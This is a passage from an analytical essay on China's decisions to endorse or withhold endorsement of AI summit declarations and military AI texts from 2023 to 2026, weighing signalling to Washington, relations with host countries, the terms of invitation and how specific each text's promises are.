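Relations had improved by the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Trump and Xi had met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term, and their governments were observing a truce in their trade dispute. Xi told Trump at the meeting that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, according to Concordia AI.

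The United States and China were still competing. In December 2025 the American government launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). China is not a member.

The New Delhi declaration was mild enough for the United States to endorse it despite rejecting global governance of AI. Because it was so mild, American officials could have learned little from seeing China among about 90 other endorsers.

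The timing is no clearer than it was in Paris. Governments kept joining after the first 80 or so had signed, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), a Chinese article about the declaration. Neither the article nor the Indian government's list shows whether China or the United States joined first.

### Whether the timing supports signalling

| Condition | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
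|---|---|---|---|---|
| An audience in Washington | Likely, with a leaders' meeting two weeks away | Present, but China gave no public reason | Doubtful, since state media addressed other countries | Possible, but no evidence of an appeal to it |
| A cost to China | Very low | Low | Very low, and the text offered benefits | Very low |
| The American position clear beforehand | Predictable | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

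No summit meets all three conditions. Bletchley comes closest to a friendly signal, but China gave up too little by endorsing the declaration to prove much. Seoul comes closest to an unfriendly one, since China might have given up some influence over testing criteria there. But China didn't explain its absence, and the threshold plan lapsed before anyone could see how much that influence mattered.

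The dates of leaders' meetings give the signalling explanation some support. Perhaps China endorses when it wants a good atmosphere for an approaching meeting. It endorsed the Bletchley text two weeks before Xi met Biden, and the New Delhi text three months before Trump visited Beijing. It did not endorse the Seoul text, and Xi and Biden did not meet until six months after that summit. Paris is the exception, because China endorsed that text more than eight months before Trump and Xi met. The rule therefore fits three summits out of four, which is no better than guessing that China always endorses. Three months is also a long time for a gesture in New Delhi to affect a meeting in Beijing.

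Export controls do not predict whether China endorses a declaration either. If China refused to cooperate on AI to punish the United States for new chip restrictions, it should have refused at Bletchley, held soon after the United States announced some. Months-old restrictions could still have contributed to its decision at Seoul, but they were also in force at the other summits.

### Direct talks and new disputes in 2026

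At the Beijing summit in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to a new round of official AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials argued that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. China could learn about the United States in the same way, so agreeing to talk is not necessarily a sign of goodwill on either side.

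China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The ministry presumably meant the first within those consultations, since the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and create a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The visit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says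 dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

AI testing is now on the US-China agenda. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not endorsed the Seoul ministers' text, which also dealt with testing. The comparison is imperfect, because exchanging methods is easier than agreeing on a risk threshold, and Bessent was describing an American expectation. But if the exchange goes ahead, China will be discussing safety testing with the United States in a forum where it has equal standing.

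Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official might therefore reasonably wonder whether the United States wants shared safety rules or mainly wants to know what Chinese developers are doing.

#### Cooperation alongside accusations

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres from which Chinese organisations rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said China had ordered few of them as it tried to build its own supply.

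Xi nevertheless called in Shenzhen for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). China was willing to cooperate on safety within days of new chip restrictions, as it had been at Bletchley.

American officials have also accused Chinese companies of copying American models. A developer can do this by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The dispute gives China conflicting incentives at summits. China might endorse a safety declaration to present its companies as responsible, but it might also be wary of telling American testers more about how Chinese developers trained their models. So far, the accusations have not stopped the two governments from agreeing to talk.

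Chinese commentators have complained that the United States promotes cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) made this accusation a week before the Shenzhen meeting, but it still supported dialogue and argued that cooperation should come before competition.

US-China relations remain fragile and could change long before the next AI summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

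#### What direct contact changes

The new talks make signalling through summit declarations less necessary, because China can tell American officials directly what it thinks about testing, incidents or chip restrictions instead of hoping they correctly interpret a list of endorsers. China also uses less formal routes, where the audience and message can be much easier to identify than those of a summit endorsement. Xinhua's *Глава МИД КНР призвал к совместным усилиям Китая и США по развитию* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two prominent American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States were able and obliged to govern AI together.

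Governments that can talk directly sometimes still prefer public signals, because a public promise is harder to abandon. China and the United States also seem to have held no official AI talks between May 2024 and the new dialogue of 2026, so China had fewer direct ways to reach Washington at the time of the Paris and New Delhi summits. But it could still speak to American diplomats, and Xi raised AI with Trump in person.

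China and the United States are also competing for the support of other countries. The American government held a second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, which brought the group to 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent only a senior adviser to speak at the UN's Global Dialogue that month. China has more to gain from impressing undecided governments in these settings than from another easy gesture to Washington, and summit hosts are often among the governments it wants to impress.

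## Relations with the host and the terms of the invitation

A government can endorse a declaration to please the host, whatever it thinks of the text. Two claims about how the host affects China's decision are often confused. One is that China endorses declarations when it has good relations with the host country. The other is that China endorses them when the host lets it take part on the same terms as the other leading AI countries, even if relations are otherwise poor.

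A friendly host might still leave China out of an important session, and a hostile one might include it for practical reasons, so the effects of goodwill and of full participation need separate evidence. Visits, disputes and agreements around the date of a summit help show whether goodwill between China and the host affects China's decision to endorse. The evidence on full participation is which meetings China could attend and whether it could comment on the text.

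### Britain's disputed invitation

Relations between Britain and China were poor before the Bletchley summit. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly visited Beijing on 30 August 2023, but less than two weeks later it emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative members of parliament wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

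Members of Sunak's party also attacked the invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reports that Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to urge him to reconsider.

The terms of China's invitation were unclear for weeks. The British government first suggested inviting only "like-minded" countries, then indicated that China might attend "in some capacity". The state-owned China Daily attacked this in a 17 September editorial, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). The newspaper said it would be "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to wait for decisions by like-minded countries, and that Sunak should either invite China "as a full participant" or accept that the summit was a tool of Washington.

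Two days later Cleverly confirmed the invitation. He reasoned that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI countries. China accepted, but on 26 October, six days before the opening, Sunak still could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

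Britain gave China only part of what the editorial had demanded. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that the Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening plenary and stressed human control of AI. Britain left China off its list of participants for the second day. China still endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so its government did not make endorsement depend on a full seat. The editorial is the plainest Chinese statement of that demand from before the summits began, though it was not a negotiating position.

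The declaration came out on the first day, so China endorsed it before the restricted meeting on the second day. But Chinese officials had been reading about "like-minded" countries since September, so the restriction is very unlikely to have surprised them.

### South Korea and Li Qiang's visit

South Korea's relations with China had worsened as President Yoon Suk Yeol moved closer to the United States and Japan. On 13 May 2024, nine days before the ministers' session of the AI summit, the Chinese and South Korean foreign ministers met in Beijing, for the first time in more than six years according to The Japan Times (2024). The Chinese minister, Wang Yi, acknowledged that relations faced "difficulties and challenges" (Xinhua's *Chinese foreign minister holds talks with ROK counterpart* (2024)).

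The ministers were preparing for a visit by Premier Li Qiang. Li landed in Seoul on 26 May, four days after the AI summit closed, for the first meeting of the leaders of China, Japan and South Korea in five years. It was his first trip to South Korea as premier. He and Yoon agreed to start a diplomatic and security dialogue and to resume talks on a free trade deal, according to DW's *Chinese, Japanese leaders visit South Korea to boost ties* (2024).

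The visit is evidence against the simple explanation that China stayed off the ministers' list because of bad relations with South Korea. If China endorses declarations to please hosts, it had an unusually good reason to do so that week.

Relations were still far from warm. The Korea Times' *South Korea-China relations remain tricky despite rare summit* (2024) quoted a South Korean expert who thought the meeting was "more symbolic than substantive". According to China, Yoon affirmed the "One China" principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, but South Korea's press release left the phrase out. Li also told Yoon that both countries should oppose turning trade issues into political or security ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier urges China, S. Korea to jointly seize more development opportunities* (2024).

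Despite these differences, Li agreed to a joint declaration with Yoon and the Japanese prime minister on 27 May, in the same city where ministers had issued their text on AI five days earlier. The leaders could not agree to make North Korea's nuclear disarmament a common goal, presumably because China objected, so they recorded that each country had restated its position. The other two leaders needed China's agreement for a joint declaration, as the APEC ministers did in 2025, and they found wording China could accept.

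Li was about to arrive, so a defender of the goodwill claim could argue that China didn't need to make a small gesture as well. That would explain why China's absence did no visible harm, but not why China was absent.

#### An invitation to the second day only

China's invitation to Seoul covered only the ministers' session. The UK government said this session included the 30 countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report, the scientific study led by Yoshua Bengio. A country could therefore qualify by contributing to the report, without being close to either host.

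The ten countries in the leaders' session were the same ten that Britain had listed for the second day at Bletchley. *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders' agreement on cooperation between AI safety institutes, published by South Korea's presidential office, acknowledged the outcome of that second-day meeting. Chinese officials could have regarded the second day at Bletchley as a one-off, but by May 2024 they could see a small group that met without them and built on its own previous work.

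The ministers' text was also tied to the leaders' declaration. According to MLex, the ministers pledged to focus on "actionable items" that would put the declaration's themes into practice. China was not in the leaders' group, which was still consulting on the declaration's wording on 20 May, according to The Asia Business Daily. So the hosts were in effect asking China to help carry out an agreement it had not been allowed to negotiate. This is the best argument for the full-seat claim, although no Chinese official is known to have made it.

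India's decision weakens the argument, because India was also outside the leaders' session and still endorsed the ministers' text. So did 16 other countries in the same position, according to the list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. However, none of these countries had an AI industry comparable to China's, so they had less reason to expect a place among the leaders.

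### France's early agreement with China

During Xi Jinping's state visit to France in May 2024, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a ten-point joint statement on AI. In it, China said it was willing to take part in the 2025 Paris summit and help prepare it, and invited France to the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024).

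Both governments could find their own priorities in the statement. They agreed to build on the United Nations' work and to respect "sovereignty and fundamental rights", a phrase quoted in Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). In the full Chinese text, published by the Shanghai news site Kankanews, they also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration.

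They did not mention the Seoul summit, which was two weeks away, but this means little because neither country was hosting it. The praise for Bletchley is more informative. China complimented the first summit and promised to help prepare the third in the same month that it stayed off the Seoul ministers' list, so it had not lost interest in the series. A week before the Seoul summit, Concordia AI saw China's endorsement at Bletchley, the French statement and the planned talks with the United States as signs that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging.

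France's offer to involve China in the preparations is the clearest published sign that China could influence the Paris text, although nobody has described how Chinese officials responded to the offer. On 7 February 2025, four days before the text came out, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China hoped to build consensus at the summit and promote the UN's Global Digital Compact. He also welcomed other countries to the next World AI Conference, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The final declaration mentions both the compact and the conference. Lin had probably seen or heard about a draft, which makes it more likely that China had decided to endorse the declaration before Vice President JD Vance explained the American refusal.

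Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as his special representative. Macron thanked Xi for this and told Zhang that France upheld its "strategic autonomy", according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). The French use the term to mean the ability to act independently of the United States, so it would have pleased a Chinese guest. Relations were still good enough that December for Macron to make a state visit to China. During the visit, the two governments issued a joint statement that refers to their earlier statement on AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic*, 2025).

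China had good relations with France and a full seat at the Paris summit. Either could explain its endorsement, so the summit is not evidence for one claim over the other.

### India's invitation after five years of hostility

Relations between India and China collapsed in 2020 after a deadly clash on their disputed border. India then banned dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok, citing security concerns. Tensions eased after Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Xi in Tianjin in August 2025, at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a political and security group that includes both countries. Direct flights and tourist visas resumed, according to IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties*.

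India co-chaired the Paris summit six months before Modi's visit to Tianjin. China endorsed the summit's declaration even though it had barely begun to repair relations with India. But France was the host, so India's role may not have mattered much to China.

On 29 December 2025, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, confirmed that India had formally invited China to the summit in New Delhi. He said the summit should stop AI from being concentrated in a few places and companies, and give all countries access to computing power, models and data (IBNS's *Big tech, bigger diplomacy*). China had been asking for much the same since 2023.

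India offered China generous terms. It invited China to its AI event as a "partnering nation" for the first time, according to Indian reports cited in Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025). A Chinese scholar, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, was also in one of the working groups. Unlike Britain and South Korea, India does not seem to have separated China from a group of closer partners.

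The thaw still had limits. The Wire (2026) reported that on 14 January 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told a visiting Chinese Communist Party official that the two countries needed the "right environment" for relations to advance. His remark implies that India did not think the environment was right yet. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* interpreted the invitation as a gradual easing of ties between countries that were still racing to build their own AI.

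China did not answer in public for more than a month. On 4 February, less than two weeks before the summit, a consultant who advises companies on Chinese policy said that the Indian embassy in Beijing was arranging visas, but neither government had confirmed the visit. China had also left Britain waiting before Bletchley, so the delay doesn't necessarily show reluctance.

The summit coincided with the Lunar New Year, China's main holiday, which would have given China a polite reason not to attend. It still sent Vice Minister Chen Jiachang, along with officials from the foreign and science ministries.

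#### What each government said the visit meant

Indian officials presented the visit as progress between the two countries. Pratik Mathur, India's consul general in Shanghai, called it a sign of "growing positive momentum" and linked it to Modi's trip to Tianjin, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. He hoped talks on new technologies could provide common ground despite wider differences. Mathur posted his statement on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, so he probably wanted Chinese readers to see it.

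The Chinese science ministry described the visit differently. In its account, which I-AIIG republished, Chen presented Xi's plan for global AI governance and China's achievements in AI. On the sidelines he met "representatives of various countries and international organizations". The ministry did not mention the thaw or any meeting with Indian officials.

Chinese scholars attributed the friendliness to India's own interests. Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at a Chinese AI think tank, told Global Times that India wanted to raise its standing by hosting both AI powers and to improve relations with China. He added that India was short of computing power and needed foreign partners.

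China's account makes it less likely that China endorsed the declaration mainly as a favour to India. Governments usually tell the recipient when they do a favour, though Chinese officials may have done so privately or may not have wanted to seem eager.

#### What refusing would have cost China

India had publicised the invitation before China replied, so declining it would have been a public snub, less than six months after the Tianjin meeting. Once Chen was in New Delhi, not signing the declaration would have attracted less attention than declining the invitation, but the Indian government was collecting signatures and would certainly have noticed.

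It is harder to say whether India would have taken any action if China had refused to endorse the declaration. South Korea didn't visibly punish China for its absence from the ministers' list, and agreed to new talks on security and trade within days. India's relations with China were more fragile, and Modi's government had staked more prestige on its summit. But India had reasons to keep relations improving.

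Refusing would probably have put more at risk in China's relations with other developing countries. Officials familiar with the preparations told NDTV that China had expressed full support for India's efforts on behalf of the Global South. If China had refused a mild text about giving every country access to AI, its diplomats would have had to explain why. Like China, India wants to speak for developing countries, and a Chinese refusal would have made that easier for India.

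These drawbacks of refusing are inferred, and the Seoul summit shows that they are not enough on their own to secure China's endorsement. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the ministers' text there, but China did not. The difference in New Delhi was that endorsing required China to accept little.

### The rank of the delegate as a measure of warmth

Governments often show regard for a host by sending a senior official. Paris is the only summit to which China is known to have sent someone more senior than a vice minister. Its delegate there, Zhang Guoqing, was a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people who lead the Communist Party.

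This fits the fact that China was on better terms with France than with the other hosts. But Macron had received Xi on a state visit nine months earlier, so China may have sent a senior guest only to return the courtesy.

The rank of China's representative is a poor guide to smaller differences in its relations with the host. China sent vice ministers both to Britain during a spying row and to India during a thaw. More than 50 heads of state were expected at the Indian summit, so sending a vice minister might mean that relations were still cool. It might equally reflect the holiday, or that the science ministry handles these summits.

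South Korea expected China to send a "ranking official" to the Seoul summit, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). The phrase suggests someone fairly senior, so it is a little less likely that the delegate lacked the authority to endorse the text.

The rank of the representative did not predict the American decisions either. The United States refused the declaration in Paris, where it sent its vice president, and endorsed the one in New Delhi, where it sent a White House science adviser.

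### Testing the two claims

| Summit | Relations with the host | Terms for China | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley 2023 | Poor | Full part in the first day, not listed on the second | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers 2024 | Strained but improving with South Korea, poor with Britain | Ministers' session only | Not endorsed |
| Paris 2025 | Good | Full part, including an offer to join the preparations | Endorsed |
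| New Delhi 2026 | Improving after years of hostility | Full part, with an expert in a working group | Endorsed |

China endorsed a British text at Bletchley in the middle of a spying scandal, which contradicts the claim that its endorsement depends on goodwill toward the host. Britain then co-hosted the Seoul summit, where China withheld its endorsement. Relations with Britain may have worsened between the summits, but they were already bad enough in 2023 that the claim would have predicted a refusal at Bletchley. Relations with South Korea, the other co-host, don't explain the refusal at Seoul either, because the two countries were repairing them in May 2024.

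The claim that China endorses a declaration when it has a full seat at the summit, and refuses otherwise, depends on what counts as a full seat. If a full seat means a place in the session that adopts the text, China had one at all four summits, so the claim wrongly predicts that it endorsed in Seoul. If it means a place in every session, the claim wrongly predicts that China refused at Bletchley. Either version fits three of the four summits, no more than the assumption that China always endorses.

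A narrower version fits all four cases: China does not endorse a text that builds on an agreement from which the hosts excluded it. The Bletchley Declaration did not depend on the second-day meeting, while the Seoul ministers set out to implement a declaration that the leaders had agreed without China the day before. But this version was fitted to the known results. The Paris text also counts slightly against it, because China accepted praise there for the whole Seoul summit, including the leaders' session. Praising a past meeting is easier than promising to carry out its decisions, so the narrower version is still plausible, but only Seoul supports it.

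The effect of the invitation is also difficult to separate from that of the wording. If the hosts had invited China to the leaders' session, the ten countries would probably have had to drop the reference to "democratic values" from their declaration, and the ministers would have had a different text to build on.

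## Declarations on military AI as a further test

The four main AI summits dealt only with civil uses of AI. Governments discuss military uses in a separate series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. REAIM has produced three non-binding declarations. China sent a delegation to all three summits but endorsed only the first declaration.

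The civil summits include only one unexplained non-endorsement by China, at the Seoul ministers' meeting. The REAIM summits on military AI add two more, under different circumstances. REAIM's declarations also became more specific over time, so they can show whether China's support falls as the promises become more detailed.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
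|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 57 states | 61 states | 35 states at the close, 45 later |
| Human control over nuclear weapons use | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| References to the UN | None | The UN Charter, UN bodies and a resolution | A UN report and two resolutions |
| International human rights law | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
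| China | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

### A general appeal in The Hague

The first text was a "call to action" from REAIM (2023), in which the endorsers mostly acknowledged facts about military AI, including that they could not foresee all its effects. Their firmest promise was to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. They invited states to write national strategies but did not say what these should contain.

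The 57 states that agreed to the call included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. China recommended working through the UN, while the United States presented its own framework, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. China endorsed the call even though the text does not mention the UN.

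Some later reports misstate which summit documents China endorsed. ThePrint, for example, described the endorsers in both The Hague and Seoul as "excluding China", but China did endorse the document in The Hague and was absent only from the endorsers in Seoul.

### Nuclear weapons and the Seoul blueprint

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, less than four months after the civil AI summit there. According to its foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), more than 90 states took part in the ministers' discussion and 61 supported the resulting "Blueprint for Action". About 30 of the governments present, including China's, did not support it.

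The blueprint covers more subjects than the call to action. Its endorsers at REAIM (2024) supported legal reviews, information exchanges between states, and controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring dangerous military AI. They also committed to further discuss testing protocols and national oversight. In one of its 20 paragraphs, they called it crucial to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

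The nuclear paragraph dominated news coverage. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) put it in the headline and described it as a ban, although the text was non-binding. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

China's foreign ministry did not explain the decision when a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit the next day. Spokeswoman Mao Ning listed China's principles, including prudence, "AI for good" and multilateralism, and said the other participants had received them well, but she did not mention the blueprint (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). The state-owned Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign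 media had "hyped" China's absence from the list, but it gave no reason for the absence either.

China probably did not object to the basic idea of human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use them, as *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, points out. But the blueprint also covers actions that inform such decisions, so it could apply to an early-warning system that uses AI to identify missile launches. China might have accepted the narrower promise but not the broader one, though no Chinese official is known to have drawn that distinction.

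### Practical steps in A Coruña

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 had endorsed the final text, "Pathways to Action", by the end, but China and the United States had not.

REAIM (2026) aims to put the principles of the two earlier texts into practice. Suppose an army is buying software that suggests targets. The 2023 text recognises a need for states to exchange lessons about reducing the software's risks, and the 2024 text commits its endorsers to discussing how to test it. Under the 2026 recommendations, the army would write testing requirements into its purchasing rules, link the software to the specific uses it had been tested for, and keep an audit trail. Its government would appoint an official to coordinate responsible use, and would consider sharing its risk-assessment methods with other states and arranging visits to research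 centres.

The recommendations are voluntary, and those on sharing information and arranging visits apply only where consistent with national security. Even so, an outsider could check whether a government had named an official or published its policy much more easily than whether it had "recognised" a risk.

China again set out its general position instead of explaining its decision. Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department told the summit that countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN in playing its due role, according to the ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He also promised that China would not join an AI arms race.

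The fullest explanation comes from Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter. According to Jin, China found principles such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the text would entrench Western dominance, and wanted to remain free to develop its own military AI. Jin added that secrecy makes compliance with any rules hard to verify, and that the text had too little practical force to be worth signing.

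Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so Jin's reasons were probably acceptable to the authorities, but they are not an official statement. They are also hard to reconcile, since a text with no practical force would hardly restrict China's weapons research, and China had already endorsed a vaguer text in The Hague. The most plausible is the wish to keep room for military development, because that concern would grow as the recommendations became more detailed.

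### Whether China avoids specific promises

China's decisions match the level of detail in the three texts. The organisers themselves described the progression, which makes it better evidence than a ranking made afterwards to fit the results. At the Seoul summit, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said the first meeting had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) warned in the same report that moving too fast could put many countries off.

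The number of endorsers suggests he was right. ThePrint's report from A Coruña quotes another UNIDIR researcher, Yasmin Afina, as saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ten more countries joined later, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), but the total remained well below Seoul's. China's absence from the 2026 list therefore stands out less than its absence from the Seoul ministers' list in May 2024, when it was the only listed participant not to endorse.

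China is also unlikely to have run out of time, because other governments joined the text after the summit and China did not.

The 2026 text also omits several parts of the 2024 blueprint that China might have disliked. It drops the nuclear paragraph, the acknowledgement of a separate US-led political declaration on military AI, and the controls on "irresponsible actors", which could have reminded Chinese officials of American export restrictions. None of these can have been the only obstacle to China's endorsement, unless China had different reasons in 2024 and 2026.

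Three cases in chronological order are not enough to separate the effect of a declaration's level of detail from the effects of other changes between 2023 and 2026, such as improvements in Chinese military AI and growing rivalry with the United States. Analysts quoted in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suspected that China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint so that it could compete with the United States in adopting military AI as quickly as possible. But China did not lose interest in AI declarations generally, since it endorsed the civil declarations in Paris, five months after the blueprint, and in New Delhi, two weeks after A Coruña.

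### The host and the American position

China's relations with the host country explain little about its decisions. China endorsed the text of the summit in The Hague even though news broke in the weeks before it that the Netherlands would join the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking machines to China. It did not endorse the text of the summit in Spain, a friendlier host whose prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had visited China in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

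A particular problem with Seoul seems unlikely to explain why China withheld its endorsement at two meetings in 2024, although South Korea hosted both. China endorsed the outcome of the summit in The Hague, which South Korea co-organised, and it also withheld its endorsement in A Coruña.

The military cases also count against a narrower explanation of why China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' text, that it rejects declarations built on an agreement from which the hosts excluded it. China did not endorse the 2024 blueprint either, although that text builds on the call to action, which China had endorsed a year earlier. China may still have resented its exclusion from the civil leaders' session in May 2024, but it has also stayed away from a declaration when there was no such exclusion.

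China's decisions do not consistently follow the American ones either. The two countries made the same choice in The Hague and A Coruña but differed in Seoul. A Coruña is the most informative of the three because the American absence gave China the same opportunity as in Paris to present itself as the more cooperative power, and China did not take it. Whatever it disliked about the text seems to have mattered more than the contrast with Washington, unless it decided before knowing what the Americans would do.

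### Votes in the General Assembly

China's general preference for the UN could explain why it did not endorse REAIM's later texts, but referring to the UN in a declaration does not secure China's support. The only REAIM text China endorsed does not mention the UN, while the other two acknowledge UN work. The 2026 endorsers also described REAIM as complementing parallel initiatives.

The General Assembly provides a better comparison because the Netherlands and South Korea took their ideas there too. They sponsored its resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). If China objected to REAIM mainly because it was outside the UN, China should have supported the same countries' resolutions in the General Assembly.

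The Assembly voted on three relevant resolutions in December 2025, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the results.

| Subject | Main content | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | Informal talks in Geneva | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Almost certainly in favour |
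| AI in nuclear command systems | A demand for human control and oversight | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Work on elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained |

China very probably voted for the first resolution. The UN named the countries that opposed it or abstained, and China was not among them. China was present, because it abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons at the same meeting.

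That vote fits a preference for the UN and also a preference for modest texts, because the resolution mainly arranged further talks. Even at the UN, China abstained when a resolution contained a demand or pointed towards negotiations. It abstained on the resolution on nuclear command systems, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. The United States, Britain and France had complained that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for these systems.

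China opposed neither version of the general resolution. The United States voted for the 2024 version but rejected the next one as a step towards "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against the draft in committee (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

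Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend the June 2026 talks. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for a UN role and for a "consensus-based governance framework with universal participation", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Taking part in such talks required little of China, but the American government was unwilling to do so.

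### The Geneva agreement on autonomous weapons

A harder test came in November 2026, when the parties met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of experts had discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for three years and adopted a final report by consensus in September, according to the United Nations (2026).

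More than 100 states wanted a binding treaty. The conference instead agreed on 21 November "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The talks are intended to end by 2028, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

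All 128 parties had to agree, so China at least did not block the decision. This at first appears to support the UN explanation strongly, because nine months after not endorsing a voluntary text in A Coruña, China let a UN conference start drafting international rules on one of the most sensitive military uses of AI.

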